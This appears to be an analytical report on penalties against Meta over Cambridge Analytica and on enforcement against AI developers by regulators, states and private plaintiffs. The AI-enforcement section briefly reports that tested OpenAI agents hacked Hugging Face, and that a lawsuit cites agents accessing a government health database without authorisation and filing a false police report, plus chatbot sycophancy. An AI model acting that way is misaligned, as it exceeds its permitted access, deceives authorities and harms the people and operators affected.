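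Meta has a much better objection to the number of violations. The jury multiplied the number of statements by the number of people, which makes most sense if those people at least encountered the statements. Some of the 2.1 million were small children, and others never used Facebook. Meta argues that the Act does not cover people who were not using the platform.

If a court counted each of the 26 statements as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $130,000. A smaller correction to the count might not help Meta much, because the legal maximum stays above $25 billion as long as 5 million violations remain, fewer than one in eight. Excluding everybody without a Facebook account would probably leave more than 5 million, though an appeal court might still order Mathew to set a new sum.

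Appeals in earlier state cases have gone in several directions, and Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiaries provide three useful examples:

- In 2014 the Arkansas Supreme Court threw out a penalty of about $1.2 billion over the marketing of a drug, based on nearly 239,000 violations at $5,000 each, because the state had used a law that did not apply.
- In 2015 South Carolina's highest court cut a $327 million penalty over the same drug to $124 million, partly because there was little evidence of actual harm.
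- In 2022 a California appeal court upheld most of a $344 million penalty over surgical mesh. It removed about $42 million because nobody had shown what salespeople said to doctors in some of the conversations that the trial judge had counted.

The California decision is closest to Nicholson's argument. The court accepted a very large number of violations but wanted evidence for each group. None of these rulings binds New Mexico's courts, and the largest of the three penalties was less than a twentieth of the New Mexico penalty.

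### Is $25 billion an excessive fine?

Meta also relies on the bans on excessive fines in the US and New Mexico constitutions. In a brief filed before the ruling, it argued that a penalty as large as the state wanted would make legitimate businesses "flee New Mexico in droves", according to MediaPost's *Meta Blasts New Mexico Request For $40 Billion Fine* (2026).

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that the federal ban on excessive fines applies to the states. The test for whether a fine is excessive comes from *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it. The money was lawfully his, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The Court ruled that a fine is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence. It found that taking all the money failed this test, partly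 because the offence had caused little harm and the maximum fine under sentencing rules was $5,000.

That reasoning both helps and hurts Meta. Courts usually give weight to the maximum that legislators have chosen, and Mathew stayed far below it. He also found deliberate deception over more than a decade, whereas Bajakajian had failed to file a form. In Meta's favor, New Mexico's legislators set the $5,000 long before one statement could reach two million people at once, and the state did not quantify the harm.

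The Supreme Court also has not decided whether the ban on excessive fines protects companies. Colorado's highest court held in 2019 that it does, but that judges should assess a repeated fine one violation at a time. Under that approach, Meta would have to show that $570 is too much for one wilful deception, rather than arguing, as it would prefer, that the $25 billion total is excessive.

Meta bases its due process argument on cases about punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996) the Supreme Court told judges to consider how bad the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual harm, and what civil penalties the law provides for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) it added that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. New Mexico's jury awarded no compensation, so this ratio can't be calculated for the $25 billion.

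However, these limits only partly fit the case. They exist partly because a company cannot know in advance what a jury might award in punitive damages, while the Unfair Practices Act states its maximum penalty. The Court has long been more lenient towards penalties fixed by statute. In 1919 it upheld a $75 penalty, more than 100 times the harm, against a railway that had overcharged a passenger 66 cents.

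Two other parts of *State Farm* are more useful to Meta. A state may not punish a company for what it did to people in other states, and a defendant's wealth cannot justify an award that is otherwise unconstitutional. New Mexico's lawyers had argued that Meta would change only if the sum affected its share price, which comes close to basing the penalty on its wealth. Meta can also point out that if every state won as much per resident, the total would be roughly $4 trillion, almost 16 years of its revenue at the latest rate.

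No American court has had to apply these rules to a consumer protection penalty of this size, so any prediction is uncertain. An appeals court will probably find it easier to reduce the penalty, or send it back to Mathew, than to hold that Facebook owes nothing.

### Free speech

C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, called the lawsuit an attempt to impose "a tax on speech" and said he was confident of winning on appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for violating consumer protection* (2026). The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements, so this argument is weak against the privacy findings. Consumer protection law ordinarily covers false claims that users control their data.

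The argument is stronger against the findings on hate speech and misinformation. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform's choices about which posts to display are protected expression. New Mexico could reply that it sued over how Facebook described those choices. But people disagree about which posts were false, and therefore about whether Facebook dealt properly with misinformation. A jury that disliked the company's choices might too readily conclude that it had lied about them.

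Even if Meta won completely on this point, the 18.1 million violations over its response to the scandal would still allow a penalty of up to $90 billion. But Mathew set one penalty for all five subjects, so he would probably have to recalculate it.

### Since the order

Mathew issued the order on the morning of 21 October, and Meta was due to report its quarterly results that afternoon. Its shares were up about 2 per cent soon after the news. They closed up 0.47 per cent, then rose another 6.7 per cent in late trading after the results, according to 정 (2026), *메타 3분기 매출 26% 늘었지만⋯소송 비용에 순익 부진*.

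The state's test was that the penalty should hurt Meta's share price, and the order failed it on the first day. The test is a poor one, though, because investors were already trading on what they expected from Meta's results, and the award was at least $10 billion less than the state had asked for. Investors may also have expected the courts to reduce it. The late rise in the share price reflects the results, in which revenue beat forecasts, as The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reported.

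Delay costs Meta money in this case, unlike in most of the earlier ones. The judgment carries interest of 15 per cent a year, the rate New Mexico sets for wilful conduct, which comes to about $10.3 million a day. Torrez expects an appeal to take three or four years. Interest over that period would add between $11 billion and $15 billion if the whole award survived, bringing the total close to what the state first requested. It would add less if the courts cut the award.

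Meta confirmed in its quarterly report, dated the same day as the order, that it intended to appeal and had set aside an undisclosed amount for the judgment. It also warned investors that it might have to post a potentially expensive bond, a guarantee that it will pay if it loses. Mathew put off deciding whether to order changes to Facebook's conduct, including the independent monitor the state wants, until he received more written arguments. By 5 December 2026 there was no public report of a filed appeal, a bond, a stay of the judgment or a decision on the monitor.

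New Mexico has also won $942 million from Meta in a separate case about children's safety. In March 2026 a jury imposed a $375 million civil penalty for misleading the public about the risks to children on Meta's platforms. After a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that the platforms were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a five-year fund to address the harm, according to PPC Land (2026). He ordered age checks and time limits but refused to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms. Meta's shares fell half a per cent, as Ortutay and Yu (2026) reported in *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory*. In September Meta asked the court to cancel both awards, and the court has suspended the judgment in the meantime.

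## Enforcement against AI developers so far

Regulators and states now apply the laws they used against Facebook to companies that build AI. European data protection authorities began in 2022, the FTC followed with deception claims, and nine American states have sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since June 2026. Companies have paid very little so far. A court annulled the best-known fine, and a larger set of fines seems to have gone unpaid.

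| Case | What it punishes | Sum or remedy | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against OpenAI | Use of personal data | €15 million and an information campaign | A court annulled both in March 2026 |
| Five European regulators against Clearview AI | Use of personal data | About €105 million in fines | No payment publicly reported; British fine still in dispute |
| FTC against Rytr | A feature that could help others deceive | Ban on the feature, no money | The FTC set the order aside in December 2025 |
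| FTC inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI | Probably statements about safety, possibly safety practices | None | Under investigation |
| Nine states against OpenAI | Statements, the product's effects and use of children's data | The states want penalties and court orders | Pending |
| Users and families against OpenAI | The product's effects | The plaintiffs want damages | Pending |
| Four campaign groups against five AI companies | The danger of the technology itself | The groups want a court order | Filed in November 2026 |

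### Italy and ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when it had no office in the European Union. On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, responded with an emergency ban, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) dates the start of the case to 30 March.

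OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after a ban by the Garante, the country's data protection regulator, and restored it about four weeks later. By then it had explained more fully how it used people's data, given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and started asking Italian users to confirm their age. The ban worked quickly because the Garante did not have to prove a violation first, and because OpenAI had no Italian users until it satisfied the regulator.

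The Garante took much longer to fine OpenAI, adopting its decision on 2 November 2024 and announcing it on 20 December. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis and had told users too little about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). Besides paying the €15 million fine, OpenAI had to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025).

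The fine equaled about a day and a half of OpenAI's reported 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion. OpenAI called it disproportionate because it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period concerned. But Italian revenue is too narrow a measure of OpenAI's gain, because the company profited worldwide from models trained on the data.

The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI on 21 March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The annulment also covered the information campaign, as Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) reported. The ruling did not clear OpenAI, because it rested almost entirely on the procedural point that the Garante had no power to judge the company, according to PPC Land's *Italian court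 kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

The fine seems to have failed because OpenAI opened an Irish subsidiary while the Garante was still investigating. That put the company under the Irish regulator, through the same rule on cross-border cases that could have taken Facebook's case away from the ICO. The Garante had referred any continuing violations to its Irish counterpart and kept the earlier ones for itself, but this did not save the fine.

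The rule has a sensible purpose, since without it a company could face 27 investigations of the same conduct. But if the ruling stands, a company already under investigation can change its regulator by opening an office elsewhere, and the new regulator may have to start again. It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed.

The Garante has continued to fine chatbot companies. In 2025 it fined Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, €5 million. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies €158,000 over Character.AI, a service on which users, including minors, chat with invented characters. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, an Italian news agency, reported that the faults included poor privacy notices, a late risk assessment and weak protection for minors. These cases all concern personal data. The Garante can examine a chatbot's age checks, but it has no general power to punish a company for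 a chatbot's dangerous advice.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs from websites and social media without asking the people in them. It built a search engine that police forces use to identify faces. Five European regulators fined it.

| Country | Date announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
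| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order that came with it |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

No regulator has publicly reported receiving any of this money. Clearview says it has no offices or customers in the EU, and it called the Dutch fine unenforceable. It may be right, because American courts do not generally collect fines for foreign governments. The Dutch regulator said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, which could affect managers who want to travel to Europe.

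Clearview is solvent, so it is not judgment-proof in the usual sense. But European regulators have had no more success collecting fines from it than they would from a bankrupt firm, and a fine the company never expects to pay does not deter it.

Britain's case has gone furthest in court because Clearview appealed there. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) explains that the regulator had also ordered changes in an enforcement notice. In October 2023 a tribunal cancelled both the fine and the notice. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* reports that the tribunal agreed Clearview's activities fell within the territorial reach of British data protection law but put them outside the law's subject matter. Clearview's remaining customers were police and security bodies in other countries, and the tribunal thought the ICO should not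 regulate the work of foreign governments.

The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) reports that the ICO won on three of its four grounds. The judges held that selling to governments does not exempt a private company from the law. RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) reports that they did not decide whether the £7.5 million fine should stand and sent that question back to the lower tribunal. In December 2025 Clearview got permission to take the jurisdiction question to the Court of Appeal. No ruling had been publicly reported by early December 2026, so more than four and a half years after the fine there was still no final judgment on whether Clearview broke British law.

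A ruling for the ICO would matter to other AI developers, since many collect training data from countries where they have no office. But the ICO may not want many more such cases. Slaughter and May's *London calling* observed that in recent cases the ICO has settled to avoid long appeals, as it did with Facebook.

People in Illinois, where state law lets individuals sue over the misuse of their biometric data, got further than the European regulators. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave the people in Clearview's database a 23 per cent stake in the company. The lawyers valued the stake at about $52 million, which Clearview could not have paid in cash. Giving them a stake avoids that problem, but it also means that the people whose faces Clearview copied will receive more if its business grows.

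### The FTC and AI deception

Most of the FTC's AI cases concern small companies that exaggerated what their products could do. It announced five of them in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* describes three of these as business opportunity schemes, an old kind of fraud that now came with a promise of AI. Another, DoNotPay, had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and paid $193,000. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of claiming that its detector of AI-written text was 98 per cent accurate when a test put it at 53 per cent.

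In cases like these, the FTC compares an advertisement with the product's performance. It does not have to decide whether the product is dangerous.

The campaign's remaining case, against Rytr, was less conventional because the company had not lied to consumers itself. Rytr sold an AI writing tool with a feature that generated customer reviews, and the FTC alleged that the feature made up details users had never supplied. The FTC argued that Rytr gave its subscribers the means to deceive consumers, and that offering such a feature was unfair. The commissioners approved the case three to two, and Rytr accepted an order that barred it from selling the feature but required no payment.

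The Rytr order lasted about a year. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and change or drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the agency set aside the Rytr order, its first such action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists only two commissioners, and one of them, Chairman Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the case in 2024. FTC official Christopher Mufarrige objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

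That objection has some force, since people can use a review-drafting tool honestly. But the speed of the reversal matters for any company under an FTC order. No judge had to approve it, unlike the attempt to end TikTok's order. A change of administration was enough, and it could also be enough for Facebook's order if the FTC wins its dispute with Meta.

The decision also affects what the FTC can do about frontier AI. Hogan Lovells concluded in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair. The FTC would not have that evidence for a disaster that has not happened yet.

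### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

Ten months later the FTC was investigating two of the largest AI developers. In July 2026 some OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Reports followed of other incidents involving both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

The FTC's inquiry began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI each a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena, more than 50 pages long. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and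 confirmed that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic warned investors that the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

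The FTC has not accused either company of anything. But it asked for both marketing materials and incident records, which suggests that it will compare what the companies said about safety with what they knew, much as it did with Facebook. Neither company is publicly known to be under an FTC order, so if the agency brings a deception claim, it will probably be able to impose duties but no fine, as with Facebook in 2012.

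Ferguson has said that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. Section 5 does not let the FTC approve products before release, so to enforce that view the agency would have to show afterwards that a release was deceptive or unfair. In July 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a long demand for documents about data security and false statements that ChatGPT made about real people. The demand has not led to a public case.

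Politics may also affect who gets investigated. Anthropic had told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the demand for its executives' testimony appeared to confirm this. OpenAI received a subpoena too, so the evidence for favouritism is weak. But if companies came to believe that the government plays favourites, a developer on good terms with it would expect a lower chance of a penalty than the law alone would suggest.

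### Nine states against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its ten counts include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. To prove deception, Florida has to show that OpenAI's claims about ChatGPT misled people. To prove negligence or strict liability, it has to show that the product injured someone. A public nuisance claim lets a court order a company to repair harm to the community, as a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to do in August.

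Florida alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and advertised it for running farms and managing health care without warning that it makes mistakes. The state also alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's case on motive includes the rise in OpenAI's valuation from about $17 billion to more than $850 billion.

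Florida named Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant from the start, which the District of Columbia had not done with Zuckerberg. The state alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features to release.

The attorneys general of eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common, but each sued in their own state's courts (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

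Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. They argue that it created a false impression of caution through its largely abandoned non-profit status, an unkept promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and an age rating of 12 or 13 and over for its app. They also say OpenAI used sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to keep people talking, and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

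OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. It had released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that all the states' allegations may date from before that release. The campaign group Common Sense Media says some of the new protections do not work as intended.

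The August changes may weaken the states' case for a court order, since a judge will want to know what is still wrong. They matter less to civil penalties, which punish past conduct. Facebook told the New Mexico jury that it had changed its policies since 2021, but still lost. These states also set penalties per violation, so a court that counted violations as New Mexico's did could impose a very large total.

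Many more states could still sue. On 12 June, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). The subpoena covers advertising, health data, sycophancy and the treatment of minors and older people. OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

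### The deaths and delusions

Private plaintiffs began suing over injuries before any state did. In the best-known case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued that August. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven more suits in California, with claims including wrongful death and assisted suicide. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that the suits allege OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

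Other plaintiffs survived, including a 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman who says ChatGPT caused her severe psychiatric harm. She sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft in March 2026, according to *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026). Four more people or families sued on the same day as the eight states. California has combined many of the suits into one proceeding, so the plaintiffs should not have to gather the same evidence repeatedly.

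These plaintiffs need to show that ChatGPT caused the injury, though not that OpenAI advertised falsely. Causation is difficult to prove when the person was already unwell. In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI said that Adam had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. His parents say it also discussed suicide methods with him. A jury could accept both accounts and still have to decide how much ChatGPT contributed.

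The law is also unsettled on whether a chatbot's words count as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a similar suit against Character.AI go ahead partly on that basis, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

### Does any case concern large-scale danger?

The cases over data and injured users are largely unrelated to whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The July incident led some states to go further. On 4 August, State attorneys general (2026) warned OpenAI that it could not control its products and that the public might soon suffer "substantial and irreparable harm" as a result. They demanded that it stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it can run them responsibly, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Alabama then issued a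 subpoena under its deceptive trade law.

The October suits repeat this concern. Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", and Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that some of the states want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. A judge who agreed would be using a law meant for false advertising to set a rule in advance.

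Applying consumer protection law to the Hugging Face hack would be a stretch, because Hugging Face was not a consumer whom OpenAI had misled, and the agents that hacked it were being tested, not serving customers. The states' most natural argument is that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models. If they won, a judge could order OpenAI to describe its testing truthfully. Making it prove that a model is aligned would be much harder, because researchers have no agreed test for that. The New Mexico judge who found Meta's platforms a public nuisance refused even to make the company redesign its recommendation algorithms.

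In November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations filed a suit in San Francisco that deals directly with catastrophe. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups argue that the companies cannot reliably control their models and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. One of their lawyers, former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, also brought the Pennsylvania woman's case.

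The groups rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, including a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25 per cent chance of AI going "really, really badly". These warnings help to show that the danger is foreseeable, but they also make it difficult to argue that the companies hid it. Facebook's opponents did not have this problem, because Facebook kept telling users that their data was under control.

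California's Unfair Competition Law gives the groups other options, because it covers unlawful and unfair business practices as well as fraudulent ones. But private plaintiffs can use it only if they have lost money or property. The state's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to counter the practice, so the groups may qualify. They would then have to persuade a judge to restrain five companies over a harm that has mostly not happened yet.

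The groups also cite Anthropic's November 2026 filing to investors, in which the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Even a rich company could not pay damages on that scale, which is the groups' best reason for asking a court to act before the harm occurs.

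## What the cases show together

Ten of the actions over Cambridge Analytica have ended, and New Mexico's has produced a judgment that Meta plans to appeal.

| Enforcer and legal basis | Years from 2014 | Sum | Share of that year's revenue | Who paid | Fault | Change required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO against SCL Elections, for disobeying a notice | 5 | £21,170 with costs | Insolvent | The company, if anyone | Guilty plea | None |
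| FTC against Cambridge Analytica, Nix and Kogan, for deception | 5 | None | None | Nobody | Uncontested finding against the firm | Delete the data and algorithms |
| FTC against Facebook, for breaking its 2012 order | 5 | $5 billion | 7% | Facebook | None admitted | New privacy programme, assessor and certificates |
| SEC, for misleading investors | 5 | $100 million | 0.1% | Facebook | None admitted | Injunction against a repeat |
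| ICO against Facebook, under data protection law | 5 | £500,000 | Under 0.001% | Facebook | ICO found breaches, none admitted | None |
| Insolvency Service against Nix | 6 | None | None | Nobody | Undisputed | Seven-year ban as a director |
| Users' class action | 8 | $725 million | 0.6% | Meta | None admitted | None |
| Australian regulator, under privacy law | 10 | A$50 million | 0.02% | Meta | None admitted | None beyond the payments |
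| Delaware shareholders, for poor oversight | 11 | $190 million | No cost to Meta | Insurers | None admitted | Internal reporting, rules on share sales |
| 46 states and two territories, under consumer law | 12 | $459 million | 0.2% | Meta | None admitted | Child-safety changes in the same deal |
| New Mexico, under consumer law | 12 | $25 billion | 12% | Nobody yet | Wilful deception, found at trial | Undecided |

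The years run from mid-2014, when Kogan's company signed its first contract, to each case's settlement, order or judgment. The shares for 2026 use Meta's 2025 revenue, which was more than $200 billion according to an Associated Press report by Schuettler. The investors' class action, the District of Columbia's suits and the Canadian case have no final result.

Apart from a sanction of less than $1 million in the users' case, everything Meta has paid or promised came from settlements. New Mexico is the only enforcer to take its claims against Facebook through a full trial and the only one to obtain a finding of deliberate deception.

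### What Meta has paid

Meta has paid or agreed to pay about $6.3 billion over the scandal. The FTC's penalty is 79 per cent of that. The rest is $725 million to users, $459 million to the states, $100 million to the SEC, about $32 million in Australia and less than $1 million in Britain. The total leaves out the $190 million from the Delaware suit, because insurers paid it and Meta received it.

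Meta now takes in $6.3 billion in revenue about every nine days. Its capital expenditures in the quarter to September 2026 were $34.9 billion, more than five times that amount, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

New Mexico's $25 billion would raise the total to about $31.3 billion, but Meta does not seem to expect to pay New Mexico the full amount. American accounting rules require a company to set money aside for a loss once the loss is probable and the company can estimate it. Meta has done so for New Mexico without saying how much. It reported costs of $51.6 billion for the quarter, including a $9.9 billion charge for the states' August settlement. The remaining costs, about $41.7 billion, were some $11 billion higher than a year earlier. If Meta booked the New Mexico reserve in that quarter, the reserve was probably below $11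 billion, and perhaps far below, since AI spending must explain part of the increase.

### Would these sums have deterred Facebook in 2014?

To apply the deterrence condition, we first discount the penalties for delay. At the 10 per cent rate used earlier, the $5 billion that Facebook paid in 2020 was worth about $2.8 billion in 2014, and the $25 billion judgment of 2026 was worth about $8 billion. Everything Meta has paid or promised, discounted in the same way, comes to about $3.4 billion.

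The table below shows the largest gain that each set of penalties would have outweighed, for different chances of being penalised. One row assumes the courts cut New Mexico's award to $3.45 billion, the most Meta said it should pay.

| Penalties counted | Certain | One in two | One in four | One in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC penalty alone | $2.8bn | $1.4bn | $0.7bn | $0.3bn |
| Everything paid or promised | $3.4bn | $1.7bn | $0.8bn | $0.3bn |
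| The same, plus $3.45 billion for New Mexico | $4.5bn | $2.2bn | $1.1bn | $0.4bn |
| The same, plus $25 billion for New Mexico | $11.3bn | $5.7bn | $2.8bn | $1.1bn |

Using a single probability for all the cases is a reasonable simplification because nearly all of them followed from the same newspaper stories. If the whistleblower had kept quiet, Facebook might have avoided them all.

That chance may have been fairly high for Facebook as a whole, even though it was tiny for any one app. If 10,000 apps could collect friends' data and each had a one in 10,000 chance of ending in a scandal, the chance of at least one scandal would be about 63 per cent. A platform that takes a small risk thousands of times should expect to be caught eventually, though it also gains from all those apps in the meantime.

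The table still overstates the deterrent effect because it uses penalties that nobody could have predicted. In 2014 the FTC's largest privacy penalty was the $22.5 million it had collected from Google, about 16 hours of Facebook's revenue that year. Based on precedent, even a Facebook lawyer who was sure the company would be caught would have forecast less than 1/200 of the eventual $5 billion penalty. Penalties can deter only companies that learn of them before they act, so the $5 billion penalty could have affected conduct only from 2019 onwards, and New Mexico's judgment could affect it only from 2026.

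### What open data access earned

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of Facebook's gain. Judge Mathew did not need one to conclude that the wrongdoing concerned how Facebook attracts and keeps people and "goes to the heart of Facebook's core business practices", as quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fined $25B Over Privacy, Content Moderation* (2026).

In an October 2012 email, which a committee of the British Parliament published in 2018, Zuckerberg proposed charging developers perhaps $0.10 per user per year to read data, including data about friends. Facebook averaged about 1.25 billion users between December 2012 and May 2015, when most apps lost access to friends' data. Over that period, the fee would have brought in about $0.3 billion if one developer had paid for each user, and about $6 billion if twenty had.

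The sums Meta has paid or promised were therefore worth either about 11 times the gain or about half of it, without accounting for the chance that a company escapes punishment. The estimates differ because the number of apps that read a typical person's data is unknown. The price is also a weak guide to the gain, since Facebook never charged it and Zuckerberg expected most developers to pay by buying advertisements or using other Facebook services.

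Another approach is to work out how much Facebook would have had to gain from breaking the rules to come out ahead. Its profits from 2013 to 2018 came to about $56 billion, worth roughly $43 billion in 2014. If Facebook had been certain of paying $3.4 billion, breaking the rules would have had to produce more than 8 per cent of those profits. With a one in four chance of paying, the threshold would have been 2 per cent. Adding New Mexico's full $25 billion raises the two thresholds to 26 per cent and 6.5 per cent.

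The relevant gain is smaller than everything Facebook earned from having apps. Facebook could have lawfully kept its platform open by telling users plainly what their friends' apps could take and letting them refuse. It gained from the deception only to the extent that people would have refused or used Facebook less. Many might have agreed, as most Everalbum users did when the company offered them a real choice about facial recognition. But even a modest number of refusals could have cost Facebook 2 per cent of its profits, because each one would have kept that person's data out of every friend's apps. The sums paid so far would probably have fallen short at a one in four chance, while New Mexico's full award could have been enough.

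### Did Facebook change?

Facebook announced its most important change, the end of access to friends' data, before any penalty. The announcement came in April 2014, 20 months before the Guardian's first report and five years before the FTC's settlement. Commercial reasons probably played a large part. In the emails from 2012, Zuckerberg complained that developers took data from Facebook without sending enough back. The 2012 order, already in force, did not stop Facebook from giving existing apps another year of access or letting favoured developers continue until 2018.

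The newspaper stories of March 2018 produced results faster than any regulator did. Within weeks, Facebook had promised to investigate other apps and to stop apps from getting a person's data if that person hadn't used them for 90 days. But the publicity gave nobody the power to check whether Facebook kept these promises. Some apps kept receiving such data until June 2020, and the judge in New Mexico's case found that the investigation was deliberately ineffective.

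The FTC's 2020 order did lead to a great deal of spending. Meta said in January 2025 that it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme since 2019. That is the company's own figure, and it probably includes engineering that Meta would have done anyway. Still, if even two-thirds of the spending was due to the order, complying has cost Meta more than the fine did.

Spending does not prove that users' data became safer. The record of violations since then is mixed:

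- In November 2022 Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €265 million because outsiders had used its contact-finding tools to copy the phone numbers and other details of some 533 million people. The regulator examined the period from May 2018 to September 2019, so the weakness survived the scandal but came before the 2020 order.
- In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over the use of facial recognition on users' photos. Meta shut that system down in November 2021, more than a year after the order took effect.
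- The FTC alleged in 2023 that Meta had not set up an effective privacy programme, which Meta denies.
- In 2026 a New Mexico court held Meta liable for $942 million over children's safety. Ortutay and Yu compared that with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion, of which it is about 1.6 per cent.

Most of the proven failures in handling data began before April 2020. The order may have improved matters, but a simpler explanation is that regulators take years to find and prove violations, so those from 2023 to 2026 may not be public yet.

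Investors seem to have treated the legal costs as a one-off rather than a threat to the business. Meta's profit for the third quarter of 2026 was almost 50 per cent below what they had expected, mostly because of the August settlement, yet the shares rose after the results, according to The Straits Times. Hong (2026), in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*, put the August deal at 1.17 per cent of the company's market value, then $1.46 trillion. By the day of the New Mexico order, Meta was worth about $1.8 trillion. Over the eight weeks when it settled with most states and lost a jury trial, its value grew by more than ten times the $25 billion award.

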